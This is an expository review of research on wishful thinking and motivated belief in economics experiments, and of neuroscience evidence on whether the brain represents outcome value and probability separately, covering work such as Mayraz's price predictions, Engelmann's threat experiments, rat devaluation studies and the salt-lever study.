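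But a paid report is also a choice, so state-dependent utility affects it too. If the student believes she has a 0.6 chance of passing and values a pound at 0.5 after a pass and 1.75 after a fail, her best report under the logarithmic rule is 0.3. She underreports her chance of passing so that more of the bonus comes after a fail, when she values money more. Reports can also overstate beliefs. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* warns that this may happen with a method that pays people either on their own performance or on a random draw. For example, someone who simply likes to bet on herself would report too high a number.

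People may also have reasons to sound optimistic. Simmons and Massey (2012) note that someone who forecasts an early finish to a project may be setting a goal. They offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions about their own team. The fans remained optimistic, and Simmons and Massey concluded that the optimism was real.

Even honest reports may not reveal a motive. Little showed in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025) that a person with a preferred conclusion can respond to information exactly like an unbiased person with a different prior. Suppose the student's evidence supports a 0.3 chance that she is well prepared, but wishing has raised her belief to 0.54. After a poor mock exam, she reports 0.23, as would an unbiased person who started at 0.54. Two political opponents who react differently to the same news may also just have started from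 different beliefs.

The equivalence no longer holds if people distort each piece of news separately, as in the second version of Caplin and Leahy's model. News that favours neither side would then move their beliefs, which could not happen to an unbiased person. Otherwise, to separate belief from preference, the experimenter has to change what people want without changing their evidence, most simply by deciding at random who gains from which outcome.

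### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz did this in his price-prediction experiment with 145 Oxford students. "Farmers" gained from a high price of wheat and "Bakers" from a low one, and each student made 12 predictions between £4,000 and £16,000. Farmers predicted £10,118 on average and Bakers £9,728. The difference of £390 is about 3% of the range and would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). The difference was £430 without four students whose predictions were far from everyone else's.

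The students showed this bias even though they had a reason to hedge by predicting prices that were bad for them. Mayraz also considered whether students who thought the task hopeless had just picked a number they liked. If so, students who thought prices were unpredictable should have been more biased, but their bias was £243, compared with £624 among those who thought prices were predictable.

He then varied the maximum accuracy bonus. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, false beliefs do harm by worsening decisions, so a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth of its size.

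| Largest bonus | Bias, all students | Bias, without the four outliers |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £206 | £382 |
| £2 | £461 | £320 |
| £5 | £662 | £575 |

The bias appeared to rise rather than shrink, but the rise may be noise, since the data are also consistent with no effect. Mayraz could still reject the model's specific prediction, with or without the outliers. Halving how much the students gained or lost with the price roughly halved the bias, as his own theory predicts, but only 26 students had the lower stakes, so he can't rule out that stakes made no difference.

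Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online with 181 people and found the opposite. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than Farmers did, so both groups leaned towards the outcome that was worse for them. Only Farmers with a high tolerance for risk made inflated predictions. This pattern could be hedging, which cautious people should do more. But the payments they describe are $8 for taking part and $10 for an accurate prediction, so the participants may have had no financial stake in the price. They also report standard errors of zero for their main regression, which makes the result hard to assess.

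In a further experiment, cattle producers watched videos of bulls and predicted their market prices as buyers or sellers. The producers were optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they also received breeding data. Evidence from people with relevant experience therefore gives Mayraz's result some support, but no study has cleanly replicated it.

### Threats and larger payments

Engelmann and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence, since each participant made many judgments. In the first, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds and participants said whether it tilted left or right. They knew which tilt would bring a mild electric shock a third of the time, and this tilt changed between blocks of trials. Their answers had no effect on the shock. Wishful thinking would cause more mistakes on the dangerous tilt than on the safe one.

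| Task | Participants | Threat | Accuracy bonus | Loss of accuracy under threat (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted patch, in a laboratory | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| One tilted patch, online | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Eight patches in a row | 426 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| Counting coloured dots | 407 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

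Engelmann and colleagues found that, on average, people were right 78.1% of the time about harmless patterns and 69.8% of the time about threatening ones. The bias was also a fairly stable trait, as people's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half.

Participants in the shock experiment also gave probabilities, which showed a bias of similar size. On average, they gave a 48.6% chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern, when the true rate was 50%. The difference is small, but people who look at the evidence selectively and allow for having done so should still average 50%, for the same reason that no choice of mock exam can make the student expect to become more confident. The researchers also report evidence that participants did not believe their answers controlled the outcome, which counts against the explanation that confusion about control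 caused the bias.

Larger bonuses did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. In the online tilt task, the bias was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 with one of £8. Participants noticed the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but extra effort can't help much once the pattern has disappeared.

The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so effort could improve accuracy. Participants who said they sometimes counted the dots became less biased when the bonus was larger, while those who never counted did not. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. A better-paid person may therefore become more realistic by collecting better evidence, without weighing the consequences of a false belief. This may also explain why other studies have found mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues cite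 one study in which payment reduced bias in what people remembered, and several in which it had no effect.

When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, average anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This fits poorly with the tilted belief. If utility is proportional to money and a small loss multiplies the odds of safety by 1.4, a loss fifty times as large should multiply them by 1.4 to the power of 50, or about 20 million. A defender could say that the bias depends on how anxious people feel, and their anxiety rose much less than the possible loss did.

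In a fifth experiment with 600 people, half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p instead. Both groups could expect to end with £8. The group facing losses showed a bias of about 14 points. The group facing gains was about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain, as though they were pessimistic. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people were hedging by betting on the disappointing answer, and the pessimism was small and not significant among those who said they liked risk. So the lack of wishful thinking about gains may partly reflect how people bet rather than what they saw.

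### When people know the odds

Researchers have found much less bias when the evidence comes with exact probabilities. In *Can wishful thinking explain evidence for overconfidence?*, Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) used three boxes of breakfast cereal. One held four light pieces and six dark ones, another held nine light and one dark, and the best held ten light. In the main treatment, the experimenter secretly picked a box and drew a piece, and participants earned $3 if it was light. They then estimated the probability that each box had been picked and earned another $3 if they were close to the correct answers.

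| Box | Correct after a light piece | Chicago students' average | Correct after a dark piece | Chicago students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four light, six dark | 0.174 | 0.228 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Nine light, one dark | 0.391 | 0.345 | 0.143 | 0.238 |
| Ten light | 0.435 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.019 |

After a dark piece, the students gave the worst box too little probability. After a light piece they gave it too much, which a wish for a good box would not explain. In both cases they moved too little from their starting belief of one third for each box, which psychologists call conservatism. If the test had included only bad news, this conservatism would have looked like wishful thinking.

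Gneezy and colleagues found signs of wishful thinking only among the most optimistic participants, who had the best box less often than their reported probabilities implied. But this is a weak test of the effect of desire, because participants already knew whether they had won the first $3 when they gave their probabilities, and a good box could help them only in one more draw for another $3.

Barron, in *Belief Updating*, varied the stakes more directly and still found no bias towards good news. Some participants had an equal stake in two possible states, while others would receive a larger bonus in one of them. Together with the cereal-box findings, this suggests that desire has little influence on beliefs when people can calculate the answer. Mayraz had expected this and deliberately left his charts open to interpretation.

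Wishes may also affect what people predict more than how likely they say it is. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl that found a bias when people named the outcome they expected, but not when they stated probabilities. If two outcomes seem equally likely, a wish could determine which one a person predicts without changing either probability. The shock experiment is evidence that wishes can also change stated probabilities, at least under threat.

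### Which models of chosen belief fit

The results are hardest on the idea that people hold back from false beliefs because of the bad decisions that would follow. Engelmann and colleagues wrote down a model that combines this cost with a mental penalty for leaving the evidence. It predicts a bias of

2aZ / (M + 2λ),

where Z is the size of the threat, a is how much dreading it matters, M is the accuracy bonus and λ is the weight of the mental penalty. If λ were very large compared with M, raising the bonus would barely matter, as they found. But the bias should still grow in proportion to the threat, and it hardly grew.

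Coutts (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, compared two restraints on biased beliefs, a mental penalty and the loss of real winnings, using a common method of paying people to report their beliefs accurately. Someone reports a probability q, and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is higher than q, she wins a prize with probability equal to that number. Otherwise she wins it if the event happens. A person who believes q expects to win with probability (1 + q²)/2, which is 0.545 if she believes 0.3 and 0.68 if she believes 0.6. If she enjoys looking forward to the prize, the payment for accuracy therefore gives her a reason to think the event likely. When only a mental penalty restrains her, a larger prize should push her belief up. When she cares mainly about her real winnings, a larger prize also increases what she loses by holding a false belief.

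Larger payments raised the reports, often away from the truth. This favours a mental penalty, and it is the evidence Augias and Barreto cite for one. Coutts was more cautious and concluded that, overall, theories of this kind fail to explain how beliefs respond to money. According to Engelmann and colleagues, he found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks.

To fit their own data, Engelmann and colleagues proposed that self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit set by the evidence and is impossible beyond it. Burgh and Melo's threshold model has the same structure.

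| Model | Larger accuracy bonus | Larger threat |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs cost money through bad decisions (Brunnermeier and Parker) | Less bias | More bias |
| Tilted belief with a fixed λ (Mayraz, Caplin and Leahy) | No reduction | More bias |
| Free distortion up to a limit (Burgh and Melo) | No change | No change |
| Result in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments | No change unless effort improved the evidence | Little or no change |

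A limit fits these experiments best, and the tilted belief fits second best. Mayraz's data point the other way on stakes, but too weakly to be decisive. A limit also doesn't explain why losses produced a clear bias and gains did not, unless hedging hid the bias for gains. Because Engelmann and colleagues devised their limit after seeing the results, it needs a new test, such as one with several sizes of threat at each level of ambiguity.

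People who respond to neither the money at stake in an error nor the size of the threat are hardly choosing their beliefs in the ordinary sense. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the process is closer to automatic, which is also consistent with Mayraz's idea that the desirability of an outcome influences how likely people judge it to be. Melnikoff and Strohminger's account, in which people treat their feelings as evidence, would also explain why the bonus made no difference, but on that account dread should have biased beliefs in the opposite direction.

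## Brain evidence that value and probability are separate

A student who gives herself a 0.3 chance of passing an exam can make the same choices as one who gives herself 0.51, if a difference in their values offsets the difference in probability. Their brains may still differ. If the brain stores how likely an outcome is separately from how good it is, an experimenter should be able to record each one separately, and to damage or change one without affecting the other, none of which should be possible if the brain stores only a mixture of the two.

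### What counts as a dissociation

Two quantities are dissociable if one can change, or damage can disrupt its brain signal, while the other stays the same. Recordings of brain activity give the weakest evidence, because activity can track a quantity that the brain never uses. Damage gives better evidence, particularly when an injury in one place disrupts the use of probability but not of value and an injury elsewhere does the opposite. With only one of these injuries, the disrupted ability might just be the harder one. Experimenters can also study intact brains by making an outcome better or worse without changing how often it occurs.

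Many brain areas become more active as expected value rises. Expected value is probability times value, so this alone settles nothing. A lever that delivers ten pellets half the time and a lever that delivers five every time are both worth five on average, and a cell that tracks expected value fires equally for both. The animal doesn't even need to know a probability to arrive at five. It can keep a running average V of what the lever delivers and adjust it after each press:

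V ← V + η(r − V),

where r is the number of pellets it has just received and η (eta) is a small learning rate. Neuroscientists call r − V the reward prediction error. For the first lever, V settles near five, although the animal has stored neither the 0.5 nor the ten. This shortcut has a drawback. If the pellets start to make the animal ill, V stays near five until the animal has pressed the lever and suffered for it several more times.

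Decision theory divides a decision into two jobs, inferring the likely state of the world and tracking the utility of each action in each state, and much of neuroscience has followed this division. In their 2012 chapter *Perception, Action and Utility: The Tangled Skein*, Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw considered several newer theories that cast doubt on the division, including the free-energy theory behind active inference.

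In the Bayesian account of perception that Gershman (2019) summarises, the brain combines a prior with the likelihood of what it observes, without using value. Active inference encodes goals in the prior. If an animal also uses that prior to forecast, it should expect an outcome less when the outcome becomes less attractive. If the brain represents value and probability separately, an experimenter could make a food less attractive to a rat without changing how strongly the rat expects it.

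### Reward probability in dopamine neurons

Midbrain neurons that release dopamine respond strongly to rewards and to cues for them. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* describes an experiment in which two macaque monkeys saw pictures that indicated how likely they were to receive a drop of juice two seconds later. The probabilities were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the drop was always about 0.15 ml. The monkeys licked more in advance when juice was more likely, so they had learned what the pictures meant.

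The experimenters recorded 188 dopamine neurons. The more probable the juice was, the larger the brief burst of firing after the picture and the smaller the burst when the juice arrived, as expected of a reward prediction error. Some neurons also gradually increased their firing as the time of the possible reward approached. This slow rise was largest at a probability of 0.5 and absent at 0 and 1. At 0.5, 29% of the neurons showed a significant rise, compared with 9% when juice was certain.

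We can't use the brief burst to separate probability from value, because the drop of juice was always the same size and so the two rose together. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* describes these responses as increasing with expected value, which depends partly on probability. The slow rise doesn't follow expected value. A 0.75 chance of juice is worth three times as much as a 0.25 chance, but the two are equally uncertain. Further tests showed that the slow rise also grew with the difference between the possible rewards, so it seems to reflect how widely the outcomes are spread, which depends on both their probabilities and their sizes.

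Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, proposed that the slow rise has nothing to do with uncertainty. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they can speed up a great deal after good news but can't slow down much after bad news. Suppose a reward of 1 comes with probability P, and the animal has learned to predict P. When the reward comes, the error is 1 − P, and when it doesn't, the error is −P. Over many trials these errors average zero. But if a neuron shows negative errors at only a fifth of their size, the average becomes

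P(1 − P) − P(1 − P)/5 = 0.8 P(1 − P),

which is 0.20 at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 at 0.25 and 0.75, and zero at 0 and 1. It has the same shape as uncertainty, although the neuron signals only errors.

During learning, prediction errors move backwards in time from the reward to the picture. Niv and colleagues showed that averaging these lopsided errors over many trials produces a slope, even if no single trial contains one. The steepness of the slope depends on the learning rate.

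Their argument relies on the low resting rate of dopamine neurons, so it doesn't automatically apply to other cells. *A neural network for information seeking* reports neurons in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, striatum and pallidum that responded much more to pictures for uncertain rewards than to pictures for a certain reward or for none. Many of the pallidum neurons responded by firing more slowly. This is better evidence that some cells carry information about probability that expected value leaves out. But if a cell responds equally to reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, its response doesn't indicate whether the juice is likely.

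### Gain size and gain probability in people

An experiment that varies only probability can't show whether a signal also depends on value. In *Distributed Neural Representation of Expected Value*, Knutson, Taylor and colleagues varied both while scanning 14 volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. On each of 288 trials, a shape told the volunteer whether the trial was for a gain or a loss, how much money was at stake ($0, $1 or $5), and whether the chance of success was low, medium or high. The volunteer then had to press a button while a white square was briefly on the screen. A computer adjusted how long the square stayed there to keep success rates near 20%, 50% and 80%.

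Knutson and colleagues found that activity in the midbrain, the nucleus accumbens (a small region deep in the brain) and the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead) rose with expected value. They then tested the size and probability of a possible gain separately. The accumbens responded to size, but they found no effect of probability there. The medial prefrontal cortex responded to both.

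People's own reports fitted this division. Those with a stronger accumbens response to the $5 gain cues reported more excitement about them, with correlations of 0.48 on the left and 0.53 on the right. Those whose right medial prefrontal cortex showed a larger difference in response between likely and unlikely gains also gave estimates of success for the two that were further apart, with a correlation of 0.51. But with 14 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.03 to 0.82, so the link with estimated probability could be very weak.

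Even at face value, these results separate the two quantities in only one direction, because the accumbens tracked size without probability but the medial prefrontal cortex did not track probability without size. The posterior cingulate and the left parahippocampal gyrus did respond to probability and none of the other factors, but Knutson and colleagues had not predicted this and did not follow it up.

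The accumbens result also fits poorly with recordings from animals. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* cites evidence that dopamine levels in the striatum, which includes the accumbens, reflect the reward probability of a chosen cue. Yamada, Imaizumi and Matsumoto (2021), in *Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Expected Value Computation*, gave monkeys lotteries in which symbols stated the probability and the amount of the reward. Signals for expected value appeared at the same time in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, and in the central orbitofrontal cortex. The scan of 14 people probably missed an effect of probability in the human accumbens, though the region may instead work differently in humans and monkeys.

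Some recording studies can't show whether value and probability are separate in the brain because of how they select neurons. *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry* reports recordings from 686 neurons in four brain regions of two monkeys. The analysis kept only neurons whose activity rose with both probability and amount, or fell with both. That makes sense for studying how the brain combines the two, but it leaves out any neuron that responds to just one of them.

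### Risk, and surprise without reward

Preuschoff, Bossaerts and Quartz (2006) separated expected reward from risk, which they defined as the variance of the reward, in *Neural Differentiation of Expected Reward and Risk in Human Subcortical Structures*. People in the scanner saw two cards drawn from ten numbered cards and bet beforehand on whether the second would be higher or lower than the first. Suppose someone bets $1 on "higher". If the first card is a three, she wins with probability 7/9 and her expected reward is $0.56. If it is an eight, she wins with probability 2/9 and expects to lose $0.56. The variance is 0.69 in both cases. Expected reward and risk were therefore uncorrelated across the experiment, so the researchers could distinguish a brain signal for one from a signal for the other.

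Activity in areas that receive dopamine followed both expected reward and risk, but in different places. The signal for expected reward came immediately, and the signal for risk came later. *Neural Antecedents of Financial Decisions* (Knutson and Bossaerts, 2007) connects expected reward mainly with the ventral striatum and risk with the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain.

So the brain tracks more than one quantity for each gamble. This doesn't show that it separates belief from preference, because expected reward and variance each combine probabilities with payoffs. An animal could learn expected reward by averaging its rewards, and variance by averaging its squared prediction errors, without ever storing a probability.

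Jan Gläscher and colleagues came closer in 2010 with an experiment that removed reward during learning. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that people first learned where each choice was likely to lead, and only afterwards found out what the final states were worth. A learner who had stored only average rewards would then have no basis for choosing, but one who had learned the probabilities could combine them with the new payoffs and choose well at once. People did this at first, but their reliance on this kind of planning declined quickly.

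The design can separate surprise about states from surprise about rewards. A state prediction error measures how unexpected a state is, regardless of its value. If someone thinks she has a 0.3 probability of arriving in a room and then arrives there, the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If she expects no money from any room and finds none, her reward prediction error is zero. If she instead arrives in the room she expected but finds an unexpected £5, only the reward error is large.

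*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* associates state errors with the lateral prefrontal cortex, the intraparietal sulcus and the anterior cingulate, and reward errors with dopamine signals in the striatum and nearby regions. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports a similar division in 28 people, with state errors linked to activity in the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, and reward errors to activity in the ventral striatum. This division is the best imaging evidence for separation because it includes a signal for what the learner expected to happen that doesn't depend on how good the outcome was.

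The striatum may be less specialised than this suggests. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) tested whether the striatum's error signal depends only on running averages or also on a learned model of which states follow which actions. They found that it reflected both, in about the proportions that best explained each person's choices. Probabilities learned elsewhere seem to feed into the striatal signal for value. This undermines the idea that the two systems are isolated from each other, although a brain that multiplies probability by value must combine them somewhere.

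### Changing an outcome's worth or an action's effect

Scans and recordings can't show that an animal uses the two quantities separately. Experiments on lever pressing can. For a hungry rat, the case for pressing depends on how much more likely a pellet is if it presses and on how good a pellet is:

benefit of pressing = [P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press)] × u(pellet).

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter changes u after the rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, either by pairing the pellets with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill of them away from the lever. The rat then gets access to the lever again, but no pellets come, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing earns. A rat with only a running average would press as much as before. Rats with moderate training press less, so they connect a memory of what the lever produces with the food's current worth.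 After long training, they often keep pressing out of habit.

Contingency degradation changes the term in brackets. Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.05 in any second when it presses, and never when it doesn't. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets with the same probability in seconds when the rat doesn't press. A press is still as likely to produce a pellet as before, and the pellets are just as good, but the rat now gains nothing by pressing. Healthy rats gradually stop pressing.

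Damage to different parts of the brain disrupts these two adjustments separately. In 2000 Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine reported that rats with damage to the dorsal hippocampus still pressed less for a food that had lost its value, but did not press less when the food began to arrive without a press. The same group later traced this deficit to the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and its connections.

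Corbit, Janice Muir and Balleine found the opposite pattern in 2001, after damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens. Their rats had two levers that earned different foods. When healthy rats had eaten their fill of one food, they pressed less on the lever that earned it. Rats with the damage pressed less on both levers, although they could tell the foods apart and still adjusted when pressing a lever no longer made its food more likely.

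Together these results form a double dissociation, so neither adjustment is just a harder version of the other. Rats with accumbens damage did not respond selectively to being tired of a food, but they still responded to free deliveries of it. This is evidence that tiring of the free pellets is not the only reason rats stop pressing during contingency degradation.

The accumbens lesion probably disrupted the use of value in choosing an action, because the rats could still recognise which food had lost its value. But the two kinds of information come together in the prelimbic area of the rat's frontal cortex. In 1998 Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that damage there disrupts sensitivity to both devaluation and contingency.

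Contingency degradation works with cues as well as levers. In *The role of prospective contingency in the control of behavior* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues gave thirsty mice extra rewards between presentations of a cue that predicted reward. The mice licked less in anticipation, and the cue released less dopamine in the ventral striatum, although the reward was unchanged. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither licking nor dopamine release fell. If the mice had wanted the reward less, both would have fallen in either case, so the difference must come from what the mice had learned to predict. The dopamine signal again behaved like a measure of expected value, which falls when either value or probability falls.

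### Wanting what was always unpleasant

In the devaluation experiments, the animals had tasted the food before and could learn its new worth by eating it or by becoming ill. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, removed the chance to learn this way. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, the rat received a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A second lever was paired with sugar water and a third with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

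Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went to it the first time they saw it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They still approached the sugar lever as much as before and still ignored the third lever. They tasted the salt again only afterwards, and their tongues and paws then showed signs of pleasure about 40 times as often as on any earlier day. When their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

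A running average can't explain the first approach, since every experience in the average was unpleasant. The rats must have kept a memory that this lever meant salt, separate from how good salt was to them. Robinson and Berridge did not measure how strongly the rats expected salt before and after the injections, but the rats had no chance to learn anything new about the lever in between, and they singled out the correct one.

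Robinson and Berridge model the change by adding the logarithm of κ (kappa), a factor that depends on the state of the brain, to the cue's learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2, it stays at −2 in the normal state, where κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If κ rises to 55, its logarithm is about 4 and the value becomes 2. The factor has to be specific to salt, because adding 4 for every cue would have raised the third lever from 0 to 4, and the rats would have rushed to that lever as well.

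Another way to model the change is to let the value of salt depend on how far the body is from its ideal sodium level. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* also uses salt to illustrate this approach. Suppose the ideal level is 10 and a mouthful of salt adds 3. An animal already at 10 ends up 3 units too high, so the salt is worth −3. An animal at 5 rises to 8, which is 3 units closer to the ideal, so the same salt is worth 3. The animal's prediction of what the mouthful will taste like need not change.

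In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The salt lever and sodium shortage together raised Fos most in part of the nucleus accumbens, by about 1,700% compared with normal rats. A shortage without the lever had smaller effects in fewer regions. An earlier experiment by Berridge and collaborators, which Bownds (2009) summarises in *"Wanting" what was never "liked"*, found a similar change in the ventral pallidum, a region connected to the accumbens. Its neurons did not normally fire for a salt cue, but they did when rats encountered the cue during their first sodium shortage.

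The new desire for salt does not affect all of a rat's behaviour, however. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which sodium-starved rats did not choose actions that had previously earned them salt until they had tasted it again. If those rats had worked out the new value of salt and used it in every decision, they would have chosen those actions at once. It seems that a rat's response to seeing a cue can depend directly on its body's current needs, whereas its planned actions depend on the value it remembers.

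Kent Berridge took the argument further in his 2023 article *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*. He argues that "wanting", the pull of a cue, usually follows what an animal predicts it will enjoy but can diverge from it completely. Besides the salt lever, he cites rats that repeatedly touched a rod that shocked them, after experimenters had paired the rod with stimulation of part of the amygdala. He sees a parallel in people with addictions who crave a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

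This evidence separates the strength of a desire from a forecast of how good the outcome will be. Someone could accept that separation and still hold that desire depends on a forecast of what will happen. The salt experiment's training results bear on that claim more directly than the results after the injections. During training, the rats strongly expected salt but did not want it at all. The lever always led to salt, so they had every reason to expect it with near certainty, and they did their best to get away from it.

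### What active inference can accept

Active inference can account for most of this evidence because its current programs store an agent's preferences separately from its predictions, so an experimenter should be able to change one without the other. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe a choice as a comparison between the states an agent can reach and the states it believes it should occupy. Devaluation changes the states the agent believes it should occupy, while contingency degradation changes where its actions lead.

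For example, suppose a rat tastes salt with probability 0.9 if it goes to one corner and 0.1 if it stays away. Its preference distribution normally gives the salty taste a probability of 0.05, but this rises to 0.95 when the rat lacks sodium.

| | Divergence if it goes | Divergence if it stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sodium | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| Low sodium | 0.02 | 2.38 |

The rat's behaviour reverses although its predictions are identical in both rows. But the modeller had to change the preference from 0.05 to 0.95 by hand, and the usual programs leave preferences fixed. A modeller could instead give the rat a fixed preference for a healthy sodium level and a belief that salt restores it. As the rats had never been short of sodium, that belief would have to be innate. Neither version explains why rats in the earlier experiments failed to choose actions that had earned them salt, since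 a planner with the right preferences and predictions would choose them. Ordinary expected utility theory has the same difficulty.

The data do count against a version of the theory in which one distribution serves as both forecast and goal. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that their agent, which learned to drive a simulated car up a steep hill, needed no notion of reward, value or utility. One distribution may be enough for the car, but for a rat in training with the salt lever, the probability of salt would have to be both close to one as a forecast and close to zero as a goal. Devaluation raises a similar problem, because the rat would have to stop expecting pellets from the lever to stop working for them, even though it had never seen the lever fail.

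Defenders of the theory can accommodate this evidence by giving the goal its own probability, but Junker and colleagues think this concession is already part of the theory. Brain data can't settle whether to call that probability a belief or a desire, because the predictions are the same either way.

Separate storage is also compatible with wishful thinking, because an agent could store probability and utility separately and mix them only when it makes a forecast. In the salt experiment, a rat that did this would expect salt more strongly once it needed it. Approaching and nibbling a lever can't show whether the rat's expectation changed, because it would do both just as eagerly if only its need had grown.

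## Brain evidence that value and belief influence each other

People, unlike rats, can tell experimenters how likely they think an outcome is, how confident they are and what they see. Experimenters can therefore look for signals in the human brain that track both what a person wants and what they believe. Such a signal has two possible explanations. The brain may represent belief and preference as a single quantity, or it may represent them as two separable quantities and combine them for some purpose, such as making a choice.

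### Value and confidence in one region

In 2015 Maël Lebreton and colleagues reported on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the region behind the middle of the forehead. Its activity rose with how much people valued something, and also with how confident they were in their rating. People tend to be surest of ratings near the ends of a scale, so the researchers used the squared distance from the middle as a stand-in for confidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, the signal then has the form

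signal = a × rating + b × (rating − 5)².

If a is 1 and b is 0.3, a rating of 9 gives 13.8, a rating of 5 gives 5 and a rating of 1 gives 5.8. Activity is a little higher for something a person firmly dislikes than for something she is indifferent to, so an experimenter who treated the signal as pure value would rank the two in the wrong order. The Paris Brain Institute's *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system* describes the same two components in recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 36 people with epilepsy.

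Two studies suggest that value and confidence are separate quantities represented in the same brain region. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned 28 people who could accept or refuse money that came with painful shocks. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value of an offer but not people's confidence while they considered it, then followed their confidence but not the offer's value when they committed to a choice. In *Absence of covert face valuation in Autism*, the confidence signal peaked slightly higher in the prefrontal cortex than the value signal. The confidence signal was also missing when people judged something other than how much they liked a face.

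Confidence in a rating also differs from the probability of an outcome. The student can be sure that she would hate to fail her exam but unsure whether she will. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* is closer to motivated inference because it concerns people's belief that they have chosen correctly. People are more confident when trying to win money than when trying to avoid losing it, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected this bias. But they presumably want to choose correctly in both cases, so their higher confidence may come from the more pleasant situation rather than from a wish to be right.

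### Adding belief to value

In *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, Rouault, Drugowitsch and Koechlin (2019) studied how people combine their beliefs with possible rewards. Twenty-two people repeatedly chose between a square slot machine and a diamond one, each showing a possible prize of €2 to €10. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swapped roles without warning every 16 to 28 rounds.

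An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each prize by its probability. In the model that fitted people's choices best, they instead added two separate attractions:

preference for the square = (1 − ω)(v₁ − v₂) + ω(B₁ − B₂).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of the square and the diamond, rescaled to sum to one, and B₁ and B₂ are the probabilities that each currently pays better. The weight ω (omega) averaged 0.69.

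The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a player believes with probability 0.7 that the square is the better payer, and the square offers €4 and the diamond €8. The square will pay with probability 0.62 and the diamond with probability 0.38, so their expected prizes are €2.48 and €3.04, and a player who multiplies picks the diamond. If we ignore past winnings, which also affect v in the full model, the values are 1/3 and 2/3. The sum is then −0.10 + 0.28 = 0.17, so a player who adds picks the square. An observer who assumed that she was multiplying would conclude that she believed the square was the better payer with probability above 0.78, and would think her overconfident although her belief was accurate.

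Rouault and colleagues could tell the rules apart because, if people multiply probability by prize, a difference in probability should matter five times as much when both prizes are €10 as when both are €2. They found no sign that it mattered more with larger prizes. The beliefs that best explained people's choices were also close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer, although the researchers inferred these beliefs from the choices and did not ask people to report them.

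In the scanner, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with both the prizes on display and people's beliefs about which machine paid more often. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region above it, varied with the sum of the two. The researchers found no activity that matched distorted probabilities. This is good evidence that prizes and beliefs are represented separately and combined when a person chooses. Belief influences value here, since people were drawn to the machine they thought more likely to pay, whatever the size of the prize. Rouault and colleagues don't know whether the same rule holds for beliefs about other things.

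### Dopamine as confidence in a plan

Active inference gives belief and preference a closer connection. In the version that Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014) tested in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, the value Q of a plan π is the negative of the KL divergence from the outcomes the agent predicts to the outcomes it prefers. The agent chooses plans with probability

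P(π) ∝ exp(γ Q(π)).

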